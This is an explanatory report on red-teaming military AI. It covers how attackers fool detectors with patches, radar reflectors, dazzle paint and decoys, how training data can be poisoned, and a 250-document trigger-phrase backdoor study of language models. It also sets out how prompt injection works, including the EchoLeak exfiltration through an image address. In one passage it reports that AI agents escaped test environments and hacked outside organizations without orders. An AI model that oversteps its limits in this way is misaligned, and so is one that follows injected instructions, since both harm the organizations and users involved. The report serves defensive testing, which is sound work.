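Serving software receives requests, passes them to a model and returns the answers. A gateway such as LiteLLM holds the keys to every model behind it, so KIberblick calls them the most valuable keys in an AI installation. The October malware copied these keys from the gateway's database, along with cloud logins and saved browser passwords.

Criminals use such keys to run AI services at the victim's expense. An intelligence service would probably care more about the questions and documents that a headquarters sends through its gateway, since these could show what the staff is planning. Reading them would be ordinary espionage, and the model would keep working normally.

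Flaws also occur in the software that connects language models to other programs. In 2023, a flaw in a math feature of LangChain, a popular framework for this, allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code on the host computer. An attacker might deliver the code by prompt injection, but the repair is to stop the software from running whatever text the model produces.

A target detector aboard a drone gives an intruder less to attack. It typically runs in a small program with no user accounts, so an intruder would more likely get in through the ground station or a software update.

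### Hardware

The hardware attacks in the Sandia survey come from research papers rather than incidents. In some, a manufacturer or supplier adds malicious circuits to a chip. In the Hermes attack, published in 2021, researchers recovered an entire neural network by reading the unencrypted traffic between a computer and its graphics processor. This required physical access to the machine, which guards make difficult in a data center, but an enemy that recovers a crashed drone has full access to its hardware. With an exact copy of the drone's detector, the enemy could then compute white-box attacks.

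In fiscal year 2025, DoD teams carried out nine missions to test the physical security of secure facilities. At multiple sites, they found weaknesses that would let someone who got inside enter the computer networks.

### Ordinary flaws in unfamiliar software

Most of these cases involve familiar mistakes in unfamiliar software, such as a key that nobody revoked or a file that can run code. An experienced network tester may not know that loading a model can run a program, or that a training job carries credentials for the data store. Smith and Ingram argue that, for reasons like these, traditional security assessments often miss the risks particular to AI systems. A tester can learn the tools without the mathematics of machine learning, which is needed only to judge what a stolen or altered model can do.

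Ordinary software flaws deserve a good share of a red team's hours because they are easier to repair than flaws in a model, but that share should have a limit. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a July 2022 workshop convened by centers at Georgetown and Stanford, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) warn that the abundance of ordinary software flaws should not distract from the flaws in AI. There will always be another server to examine, so a red team that chooses its tests by how easily the flaws can be fixed may never get to the model.

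### What changes on a defense network

Isolating a network protects against theft more than sabotage. The torchtriton package and the LiteLLM malware both had to send the data they collected to the attacker, and LiteLLM limited its warning to people who had installed the malicious version on internet-connected computers. On a properly isolated network, the same code would run but could not send the data out. Code written to delete footage or alter a model needs no outside connection once inside, and it can still arrive in the libraries and model files that people have to bring in.

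A network that accepted only packages at least a week old would have avoided the October LiteLLM release. But this delay also leaves every known flaw open a week longer, so it makes sense to delay routine releases and let urgent fixes through after an inspection. The delay doesn't protect against malicious code that nobody notices within that week.

An isolated network may also have radio links. In its report for fiscal year 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio had critically disrupted missions in its assessments. Some weapon programs told GAO that they had no strategy for zero trust, the principle of verifying every request, even from inside the network, because their systems had no network connectivity. That may be a good reason for some equipment, but it would be a poor one for a drone, which depends on a radio link and receives updates from another computer.

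In accreditation, an official accepts the risk of connecting a system to a defense network. The DoD requires cyber testing during the development of all its systems, including prototypes, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*. But an approved system's defenses can still fail. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that officials at one DoD agency expressed confidence in their systems but offered a list of security controls instead of test results. Test teams routinely defeated poorly implemented controls, according to a passage quoted in The Hill's *GAO audit reveals cyber vulnerabilities in US weapons systems*. AI probably adds to the problem, because a model retrained every day soon differs from the one the official approved.

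A red team can't attack a contractor's cloud servers without the contractor's consent, and DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* names testing in commercial clouds as a challenge. A contract can require that consent, along with basic security. But in 2021, GAO found that of the four military services it reviewed, only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on putting cybersecurity requirements into contracts. The need for testing has grown since then because, according to DOT&E's latest report, heavier use of the cloud concentrates the cyber risks of several missions on shared infrastructure.

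With a commercial model, the DoD may control even less. The vendor holds the training data, the build system and often the weights, so defense testers can examine only the gateway, the accounts and the software around the model. They have to rely on the vendor's tests of the earlier stages or negotiate access to them.

### What official testing has found

In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E judged whether 12 systems were survivable, meaning able to withstand attack and still do their job. It rated six as survivable, two as partially survivable and four as not survivable. Cyber weakness was the main reason for the failures. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems, or 30%, had passed. The improvement could be luck, because even if the pass rate were still 30%, six or more of 12 systems would pass about one time in eight.

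These figures cover military systems in general, not only AI-enabled ones, and they partly reflect what the testers looked for. DOT&E notes that among threats other than physical weapons, it tests most often against cyberattack. Its Cyber Assessment Program lists 72 events for the year, only one of them under AI and machine learning. The program also took part in an exercise that paired attacking and defending AI tools, and it held three working groups on how to assess such systems. Official testers have so rarely looked for anything other than intrusion that their findings can't show it is the greater danger to military AI.

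However, there is strong evidence that intrusion is a real danger. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal year 2022 report that years of its assessments supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached DoD networks. The 2025 assessments found that connections between systems magnify local weaknesses, so a flaw in a minor system can put an important one at risk. An AI pipeline has many such connections, since its footage, training servers and users may all be on different networks.

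But the same assessments found that DoD red teams are having more trouble getting into networks and staying there. DOT&E asks for better resources for the teams. This trouble could mean that the defenses have improved, or that the teams have fallen behind the states they imitate. If the defenses have improved, an additional hour of intrusion testing is worth less than it used to be, at least on networks that testers already know well. That may not apply to a new training platform or software factory that no red team has attacked.

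Testing also tends to come late. GAO reported in 2018 that the DoD was routinely finding cyber weaknesses late in development. Its July 2026 assessment found that fewer major weapon programs than a year earlier had completed cybersecurity assessments before key milestones. Among faster-track programs, which are meant to produce prototypes or equipment within five years, only four of 19 had done the recommended assessments or planned to do them before moving on, compared with three of 12 the year before. Some programs plan to test later than GAO's benchmark recommends, when flaws are usually harder to fix.

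Official tests may also become less thorough. Staff cuts since May 2025 limit the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight, according to a GAO report quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A drop in reported weaknesses over the next few years could simply mean that fewer people were looking. Some tests already leave gaps because certain networks or subsystems are off-limits to DOT&E's testers.

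### AI agents as intruders

Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads the DoD's cyber defense command and the agency that runs much of its network, told a conference in September 2026 that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, "to our potential peril". DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports that defenders used to concentrate on critical flaws, but AI now lets an attacker chain together flaws that look insignificant on their own. Stanton also said that zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which no fix yet exists, had increased tenfold.

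Chaining minor flaws suits machines better than people because there are so many combinations to try. A system with 40 minor flaws has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. A person who spent ten minutes on each group of three would need about 1,650 hours, or most of a working year, so it would be reasonable not to try. An agent can work through the list with little effort, even if nearly every combination is useless. A red team that records minor flaws but never tests them together therefore misses a kind of attack that has become practical.

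The evidence that agents can break into real organizations is better than the evidence about cost. Several leading AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their own agents had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organizations that no one had ordered them to attack. Anthropic reported its fourth such incident on September 9. The incidents don't show how agents would fare against a well-defended military network, or how much money an enemy would save by using them. The tenfold figure is also hard to interpret without knowing who found the flaws, because defenders can repair the ones they find first.

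AI tools that make intrusion easier also help defenders. DOT&E wants to give DoD red teams AI-enhanced tools, and the Army is developing agents to hunt for intruders on its networks. If agents do the routine searching, human testers will have more time for work that agents do badly. Stanton won't allow agents on the network unless their operators understand what they are doing, because a configuration change could cut off a soldier's radio during a fight. Stanton suggested using digital twins, working copies of a network, to predict such effects. A red team could run its own agents on the same copies.

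## Checking whether a computed perturbation would work in the field

A pattern computed to fool a detector has to survive printing, weather, distance and a camera the attacker doesn't control, whereas a stolen password gives the same access in the field as in a laboratory. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested how much of the laboratory effect remains. They work at RAND, a research organization that does many studies for the US government.

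Researchers imagined the US military looking for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, radar and intercepted voice traffic. AI sifts each feed, people check what it finds, and the enemy tries to stay hidden. The researchers concluded that attacks designed to hide things from AI pose less risk to the DoD than academic research implies, and that ordinary tricks are often cheaper and work better. Their experiments support this more strongly for cameras than for radar or voice.

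### Patches on a jeep

The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it at heights up to 400 feet. They attached printed patches to the jeep and laid others along its route. They had computed the patches against three Faster R-CNN detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, though a separate digital test suggested that attackers with less knowledge do nearly as well.

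When the team digitally pasted the patches into pictures from the detectors' training sets, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. The real jeep was harder to hide. None of the detectors had a category for jeeps, and one often labeled it a building, but without patches they all located it in most frames. At about 100 feet, the patches made detectors identify the jeep as two objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared. Even below 100 feet, the attack only partly succeeded, because an operator who sees two boxes on a road will probably take a look.

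An earlier trial, reported in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), found an effect from higher up. The researchers put printed sheets on the roofs of three real cars and filmed them from above. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives the heights as about 40 meters over a street and 60 meters over a car park (130 and 200 feet), and the sheet size as 119 by 84 centimeters. Its table of physical results reproduces the 2021 figures, so the two papers should be counted as one field trial.

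The sheets cut the detector's average confidence that it was seeing a car by 25 to 80%. Height may also matter. In sunlight, confidence fell by 75% over the street and 49% over the car park for a parked gray car, and by 71% and 25% for a white car. The two sites differed in other ways too, so height may not be the only reason. The detector can also lose confidence without missing the car. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the system reports everything above 0.4, it still reports the car.

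### How often a hidden vehicle reappears

Video gives the defender many chances. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle in 99% of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second. The detector then finds the vehicle in 1% of frames:

30 × 0.01 = 0.3 detections a second, or one every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that a clever algorithm could build an accurate track from these glimpses. They add in an endnote that the figure assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely.

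That describes video poorly. At 25 miles an hour, a vehicle moves about 15 inches between frames, and the light, the angle and the patch hardly change, so a patch that worked in one frame will probably work in the next. The 1% of frames in which it fails will therefore come in runs. At 30 frames a second, an average of 0.3 frames fail each second. If a run lasts L frames on average, a new one starts every L ÷ 0.3 seconds on average, so two-second runs (60 frames) start only once every 200 seconds.

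The patch hides the vehicle in 99% of frames in every row of this table, but the grouping matters a great deal if the vehicle needs 30 seconds to cross the camera's view.

| How the failures fall | Average time between sightings | Chance of crossing unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 3.3 seconds | About 0.01% |
| In runs averaging two seconds | 200 seconds | About 85% |
| For a whole crossing or not at all | One crossing in 100 | 99% |

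The middle row assumes that the runs begin at random. Nobody seems to have measured how frames actually group into runs for a military detector. The car trial suggests that the runs would be long, because the strength of the patches varied with the car and the site, which don't change from frame to frame.

Independent failures don't always help the defender either. Some trackers discard a detection that lasts a single frame, since it may be a false alarm. A tracker that requires three consecutive detections would take about nine hours, on average, to register the vehicle in the first row.

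The argument is stronger against weaker patches. If a patch hides the vehicle in 90% of frames, two-second runs of detections come every 20 seconds, and most 30-second crossings result in a sighting. A test report should therefore give the longest stretch without a detection as well as the success rate. The team can work this out from video it will already have.

### Reflectors against radar

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night, but people need special training to read the images, so armed forces have good reason to have AI read them. An enemy can alter the image with corner reflectors, metal plates joined at right angles that reflect pulses straight back to the radar and show up as bright spots.

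Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors only in simulation. They trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in radar scenes. It scored 57% on mean average precision, a measure of how accurately it located and labeled the vehicles. A simulated reflector one foot wide at the center of each vehicle cut the score to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene made no difference. After the team retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors in them, its score recovered to 56%.

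Putting a reflector in the middle of a vehicle caused the drop to 32% and required no computation. When the team tried to compute the best positions for three reflectors, an existing search method kept getting stuck, so they tried every position on a few pictures instead. The retrained detector's recovery to 56% was measured with the same reflector in the same place, so it may not hold if an enemy notices the improvement and moves the reflector.

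Later work suggests that moving the reflectors could matter a lot. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) computed positions and orientations for four reflectors on and near a vehicle, for a radar looking from an unknown direction. The reflectors made a recognition model misidentify the vehicle 69% of the time, compared with 7% when their positions were random but still covered every direction. The rate was 82% with eight computed reflectors and 41% with three.

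This result isn't directly comparable with RAND's, because RAND's detector had to find vehicles in a larger scene, while this model only had to name the vehicle in a picture already centered on it. Misnaming a tank may not save it if the system still reports a military vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on a SAR system, and that their simulation leaves out radar shadows. If the vehicle moves, its crew has to realign the reflectors by hand. But for a radar that watches parked launchers, RAND's judgment that reflectors are a poor choice looks weaker now than it did in 2022.

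### Disguising a voice

The voice experiment is the best evidence that crude methods can beat computed ones, but the comparison was uneven. The team tested a speaker-identification program on Mandarin recordings from 100 people, which they altered in four ways.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed perturbation | 70% |
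| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate means recording fewer measurements of the sound each second. A 10% cut was enough to do serious damage, and a human listener wouldn't notice it.

The computed perturbation came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which adds faint noise to make a transcription program output words that nobody said. In one of the team's tests, the spoken words "we plan on retreating" came out as "continue forward". The attack can work every time against the transcription program it targets. The team measured it against a program that identifies speakers, so the 70% shows how well the attack carries over to a task it wasn't built for. An attack computed for speaker identification might have beaten the static. One such method, FAKEBOB, was reported in 2021 to succeed 70 to 100% of the time through a loudspeaker and microphone, although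 typically in a quiet room.

When the team plotted statistical features of the recordings, those with crude changes (static, low volume or a reduced sampling rate) also stood apart from the originals, while the computed ones were much harder to distinguish. A defender could weaken the effect of the most successful change by converting every recording to the same low sampling rate before analysis.

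When the team sent recordings over a real radio link, the received audio was too noisy for the transcription program to work properly, whether or not anyone had altered the recordings. The noise therefore gave the speakers some protection. A planner who wants to know how a voice system fails should probably first test it over a poor radio link.

### What the RAND tests left out

The study covers only attempts to hide, so it doesn't test decoys or other false positives, in which the enemy makes the AI report things that aren't there. These can be easier for an attacker to produce, because a decoy only has to look right once to make the defender waste time or a missile.

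It also leaves out digital delivery, in which an intruder changes the picture after the camera has taken it. The digital patches were almost completely successful, which shows what this could achieve, but the team reasoned that an intruder with that much access could do more destructive things. They warned that success rates for the physical attacks they tested depend on the particular model. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that those results were cherry-picked.

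The models have aged too. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, and the study could not include detectors released after 2022. Newer detectors are not reliably harder to fool. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a clothing pattern against Faster R-CNN and tested it digitally on several other detectors. It hid people from Faster R-CNN 93% of the time, from YOLOv8 66%, from YOLOv9 56%, and from the much older YOLOv3 only 40%. A pattern computed against YOLOv8 worked 67% of the time on YOLOv8 and 14% on YOLOv9. The model used to compute the pattern seems to matter at least as much as the age of the target detector, so results for one detector are weak evidence about its replacement.

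### Field trials since the RAND study

The clearest military interest comes from China's National University of Defense Technology, where Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed patches that hide people from detectors in thermal cameras, as described in *AdvDyn*. These cameras form pictures from heat, and aluminum foil looks cold even on a warm body because it gives off little heat radiation. The team put patterns of foil and insulating tape on people and computed different patterns for different surroundings.

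| Pattern computed for | Success indoors | Success in open country | Success in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 94% | 82% | 53% |
| Open country | 93% | 91% | 31% |
| A city | 94% | 69% | 80% |

Someone wearing the country pattern who walked into a city would lose most of the protection, so the team built a panel of 24 cells whose heat radiation changes with a small voltage, letting the wearer switch patterns. The panel succeeded 82% of the time in open country and 56% in the city, less often than foil and tape. The main distance tests ran from 2 to 8 meters, and at 8 meters the general pattern still worked about 90% of the time. Few military sensors are used at such short range. Chen and colleagues say the same trends held beyond 15 meters but give no success rates for that distance.

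Much of the other new research also avoids the problem that made the patches on the jeep fail. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), another study of infrared patches, used a camera on a tripod and kept only pedestrians more than 120 pixels tall in its detector data. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested vehicle patterns in a driving simulator and on toy-sized cars at 1:24 scale. These choices make sense for comparing attack methods, but they leave RAND's finding about distance largely untested.

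A trial with flying drones challenges the RAND conclusion more seriously. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked drones that automatically follow a person. These drones estimate distance from the size of the box their tracking model draws around the person. A shrinking box normally means the person is moving away, so the drone flies closer. The team covered an umbrella with a computed pattern that makes the model draw the box too small, so the drone keeps approaching until someone can catch it with a net gun or it crashes.

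The umbrella worked every time against a drone that the team had built, whose tracking models they knew fully. It also pulled in three commercial drones whose software they hadn't seen, two from DJI and one from HoverAir. The attack keeps working from frame to frame, partly to get past defenses that look for inconsistencies, so the 3.3-second figure, which assumes independence, would be unreliable here.

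The umbrella was tested mainly on tracking from within 20 meters, which is inside RAND's 100-foot limit. It changes little for a surveillance drone high overhead, but when a small drone has to come close, the distance limit no longer protects the defender. A self-guided attack drone also comes close, but at 20 meters a second it covers the last 100 feet in a second and a half, which leaves little time to fool it.

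These outdoor trials used real aircraft, but not military ones. DARPA's page on SABER, its AI red-team program, says that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers have mostly worked in laboratory conditions, with complete control over the data and access to the model. DARPA also says that nobody has a well-developed way to test fielded systems for these attacks, so the lack of demonstrations partly reflects a lack of tests and does not show that the attacks fail in the field. SABER is a 24-month program with exercises on ground and air vehicles in battlefield settings, which could supply some of the missing evidence.

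### Checks before paying for a perturbation test

A field test needs a vehicle, aircraft, a test range and people who can compute the pattern. A planner can rule out many proposed tests by asking a few questions about the system first.

Range is best measured by the number of pixels that fall on the pattern, since a longer lens can make up for distance. In an invented example, a camera looking straight down records 1,920 pixels across a view 70 degrees wide. From 100 feet, a 15-foot vehicle is about 200 pixels long and a 3-foot patch about 40. From 400 feet, they shrink to about 50 and 10. If the detector can find a 50-pixel vehicle but the patch needs 40 pixels to work, the patch is useless from 400 feet.

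With a lens four times as long, both sizes return to what they were at 100 feet, and the patch may work again if haze and blur don't degrade it too much. Zhang and colleagues estimate that patches would have to be at least the size of football fields at realistic surveillance distances. A planner should check this estimate against the lens in use. The defender can also shrink the pictures before analyzing them, which blurs the pattern without hiding the vehicle. If the system already analyzes each picture at several sizes, the test should include that step, or it will exaggerate the threat.

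**Viewing angle.** The attacker has to guess where the camera will be. Yan and colleagues designed their clothing to work against drones, but during training they simulated cameras only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. That range suits a low drone some distance away, so the results are weak evidence about a drone directly overhead. Direction also mattered for the radar reflectors, which fooled the model up to 99% of the time when the attacker knew the radar's exact direction, compared with 69% for four reflectors when the direction was unknown. Test flights should cover the angles that operators normally use, including some that the pattern was not computed for. A pattern that works only from the side is still worth testing against a camera on a fixed post.

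**Sensor fusion.** A system that combines sensors well is harder to attack, because a printed patch won't fool radar and a reflector won't fool an ordinary camera. Zhang and colleagues point to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and laser ranging, but in the last 5.6 seconds its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, each time discarding the record of where she had been. An attacker who could make a detector's labels change repeatedly might cause the same failure without hiding anything.

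The planner should ask what the system does when its sensors disagree. A majority vote can fail if two of three sensors perform poorly in the same scene. If the system sends the picture to a person when sensors disagree, the test should measure whether that person notices the vehicle. Many small drones carry only one camera, so this check gives no reason to skip the test for them.

Once the defender has recognized an adversarial pattern, retraining the model to resist it is often easy. RAND estimates that a software update takes hours and developing a fix takes days to weeks, while the time needed to notice the attack is highly variable. Suppose a defender takes ten days to notice the attack, two to retrain the model and one to deliver it. The attacker then has 13 days, and halving the retraining time removes only one of them. The planner should therefore find out how often someone compares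 the detector's output with the raw video.

An adversarial pattern that soon stops working may still last long enough for one night's operation. Fast retraining also helps the defender less if the attacker can change patterns quickly. RAND thought an enemy would be unlikely to keep repainting a patch the size of a football field. The Chinese panel can change its pattern with a voltage, although its 24 cells allow only coarse patterns.

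Every test of a computed pattern should include simple alternatives, to show what the computation added. In the digital tests by Woo and Lee, a detector scored 56% on unaltered pictures of cars. A computed patch on the roof cut this to 6%, but a patch with a random pattern cut it to 20%, so most of the drop came from covering the roof rather than from the computation. The computation made more difference in the thermal tests, where the computed pattern had a 41% higher success rate than a plain black square of the same size.

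The comparison should also include ordinary camouflage. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled pictures of real military vehicles under foliage, netting and multispectral camouflage. In these close-up, ground-level pictures, the vehicles were generally clearly visible, and the main difficulty was telling their types apart. Netting may work better at a distance, where less detail is visible.

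The comparison should also include human observers. According to *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), many computed patterns are conspicuous or use colors that are hard to reproduce in pigments and textiles. The paper proposes patterns that resemble normal military camouflage, partly as a tool for defense red teams. A bright patch that hides a truck from the detector may reveal it to an operator watching the same video. Adding a random pattern, a blank sheet and a net to the flight plan requires little more than printing and some extra flight time.

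## Finding the attacks that need no break-in

An enemy can paint its trucks to fool a detector that watches a road. Isolating the network, revoking every old key and guarding the build system won't stop this attack, because the model still receives images of the painted trucks through its own camera. This is the main argument against spending most of a red team's hours on intrusion.

Waltzman and Szayna had already noted in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (2019) that a security breach is usually defined as getting past a system's protections, but an attacker can deceive a machine-learning system without entering it. In one experiment they cite, a vision system mistook a rotated revolver for a mousetrap. They expected incident-response teams to have no experience with such cases. An enemy can arrange the scene a vision system sees, and can also supply some of a model's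 training data and some of the text a language model reads.

### Tires on Russian bombers

In August 2023, satellite pictures of Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine, showed bombers with car tires laid across their wings. DroneXL (2024) later reported up to 20 tires on each wing of the Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, in the Arctic.

The belief that the tires were meant to fool AI rests largely on one remark. At a think-tank event in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane from above with tires on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this as official confirmation of Russia's purpose. But the quoted words don't mention Russia, and Moore was explaining why troops need to be able to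 retrain models quickly, so the remark is only weak evidence of what Russia intended, though it is good evidence about vision models.

The War Zone's theory was that the tires would confuse missiles such as Storm Shadow, whose infrared seekers compare the scene with a stored library of images. Software can do that matching without machine learning, so the target may not have been a trained model. In that case, the tires were an ordinary deception that also causes problems for neural networks.

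Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases on June 1, 2025 destroyed 12 aircraft, including seven Tu-95MS bombers, four of them at Olenya, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). In Ukrainian footage described by SOFX, one of the aircraft under attack is partly covered with tires. The attack probably did not test whether tires can fool computer vision, because Janes thinks that pilots probably steered the drones by hand at the end, and a person can still recognize a plane with tires on it.

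Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and continued under AI control along a planned route. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that developers trained some of the algorithms on images of aircraft in Ukrainian museums. Those aircraft presumably had no tires laid on top of them. To learn whether the tires had any effect, an analyst would need to know which drones found their targets without a pilot and whether those targets were covered with tires.

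### Striped trucks and the race to retrain

In the spring of 2026, pictures appeared on social media of Russian army trucks painted with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). The paint is probably meant to confuse AI, because it makes a truck easier for a person to see. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), says that it pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the pictures the model learned from. A painter can do this without computing a gradient, by making a reasonable guess that the training set contains few striped trucks.

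Nobody has published a measurement of how well the stripes work. Newdick notes that they may not affect infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths. An expert quoted in France 24's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the result also depends on whether the paint hides the truck's heat. A Ukrainian officer, Kolesnyk, promised to "hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos", according to UNITED24 Media, but an officer would say that whether or not the stripes worked. Nor can we tell from burned trucks how many others the software missed.

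Any benefit from the stripes probably comes early, while software is searching a wide area and before a person has looked at the truck. Brave1, Ukraine's defense innovation platform, says that a human always authorizes a strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. But that person can only judge the trucks that the software shows them.

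The experts Chapple interviewed in *Zebra Trucks* expect any vivid pattern to work only for a short time. Humphreys says developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. A drone filming at 30 frames a second collects 5,000 pictures in under three minutes, but if they all show one truck on one road, they are nearly identical. Developers need pictures of different trucks, roads and weather, or artificial images to fill the gaps. Moore feared that an army might spend six months adapting to tires on aircraft wings, only for the enemy to put something else there the next day.

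How much the paint protects the trucks depends on how quickly Russia changes the pattern and how quickly Ukraine updates its model. Suppose Russia changes the pattern every 30 days and each new pattern works until Ukraine fields an updated model. If the update takes 13 days, the paint works 43% of the time. If it takes five days, the paint works 17% of the time, and if it takes more than 30 days, the trucks are always protected. A model trained on many odd patterns may also work against the next one, although Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to cope with an endless supply of them.

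A red team can measure this delay by painting a few vehicles in a new pattern, driving them past the cameras without telling the developers, and counting the days until the detector recovers. The pattern doesn't have to be computed. RAND's computed patches stopped working when the drone flew too high for its camera to resolve them, but broad stripes over a whole truck should remain visible from farther away.

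### Decoys and false signals

Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed drones made of foam or wood into its attacks on Ukraine. They carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly, to make them look like armed Shahed drones on radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys make up half of the drones launched and puts their price at under $10,000 each.

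A Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. If a $10,000 decoy draws a $500,000 missile, the defender spends 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine responded partly by building cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone, which limit the financial loss even if the radar operator or a classifier still can't tell decoys from armed drones.

There is less evidence that decoys fool machine recognition. Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk and then founded a decoy company, argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing and classification. But he calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". The success he describes from his own experience was against people, when a fake radio call brought Russian soldiers out of a bunker to check a trench.

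Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac, most likely to draw missiles away from the real ones. Such simple decoys may not work for long. General David Allvin, the US Air Force chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because a decoy also has to imitate the signals and daily activity of a real aircraft. Maurin also expects a model to recognize a fake signature once it has trained on confirmed examples. Even a decoy that the model rejects, however, may take some of an analyst's time.

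China is preparing for this kind of fighting too. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. They also learn to feed poisoned data into an opponent's systems. This is evidence of interest in these methods, but there are no battlefield results yet.

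Like the blurred logos on phishing pages, these wartime tricks needed no break-in, and none shows any sign of a computed pattern.

### Poisoning through public and battlefield data

Smith and Ingram point out that most organizations rely on public or commercial datasets because collecting and labeling data is expensive. An attacker may therefore get material into a training set by publishing it on the web, without breaking into any system.

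In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a language model took roughly the same number of documents regardless of the size of its training set. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish when given the phrase, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the attacker had needed a fixed share of the data, the largest models would have required over 5,000 documents.

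Writing 250 web pages is easy, particularly with a language model's help. But the experiment put the documents straight into the training data, so it doesn't show how many would get past a developer's filters. Gibberish is also a simple behavior to teach, and users would soon notice it. An intelligence service would want a subtler behavior, such as playing down reports about one unit, and teaching that might take more documents. The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task. A defense contractor is more likely to fine-tune a model than to train one from scratch, though it usually has more control over the data used for fine-tuning.

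Military image models have another source of data that the enemy partly controls. Ukraine trains its models on new footage from the front every day, and Russia decides what much of that footage contains. Russia could drive striped trucks around for a month until the detector learned to associate stripes with trucks, then paint stripes on cheap wooden frames to use as decoys. Newdick suggests that developers could teach drones to hunt for the striped pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it, but that would make the decoys more effective.

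In this example, every label in the training set would be correct, so checking them would reveal no errors. Decoys can also corrupt the labels. If an annotator mistakes a wooden tank for a real one, the false label enters the training set without a break-in. Smith and Ingram cite research showing that changed labels alone can plant a backdoor. An enemy using decoys has far less control over the labels than one who breaks into the data store, so a general loss of accuracy seems more likely than a precise backdoor.

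There are no public reports of an army poisoning a detector in this way. A developer can easily test for the weakness by keeping a set of pictures, including striped decoys and plain trucks, out of training and running each new version of the model on it. If the model's score on the decoys gets worse after a month of new footage, someone should look at what the enemy has been showing the cameras.

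### Instructions hidden in text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. For example, it might receive a command to summarize ten intercepted messages, followed by the messages. If one of them contains an instruction not to mention a certain bridge, the model may follow it, because nothing in the stream reliably separates the user's commands from the enemy's words. This attack is called prompt injection. Intelligence staff can't avoid it by refusing text from the enemy, because reading such text is part of their job.

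The flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant that Smith and Ingram mention shows how an injection can turn into ordinary data theft. Aim Security found the flaw and disclosed it in June 2025 under the name EchoLeak. An attacker would send an employee an email containing instructions written for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email along with internal files. The instructions made Copilot put information from those files into the web address of an image. The employee's software then loaded the image automatically, and the request carried the information to the attacker.

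The employee didn't have to click on anything, and the attacker needed no password or malware. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected, so the method of theft was demonstrated but has no known victims. If someone had used it, an incident database might well have recorded a data leak without mentioning AI.

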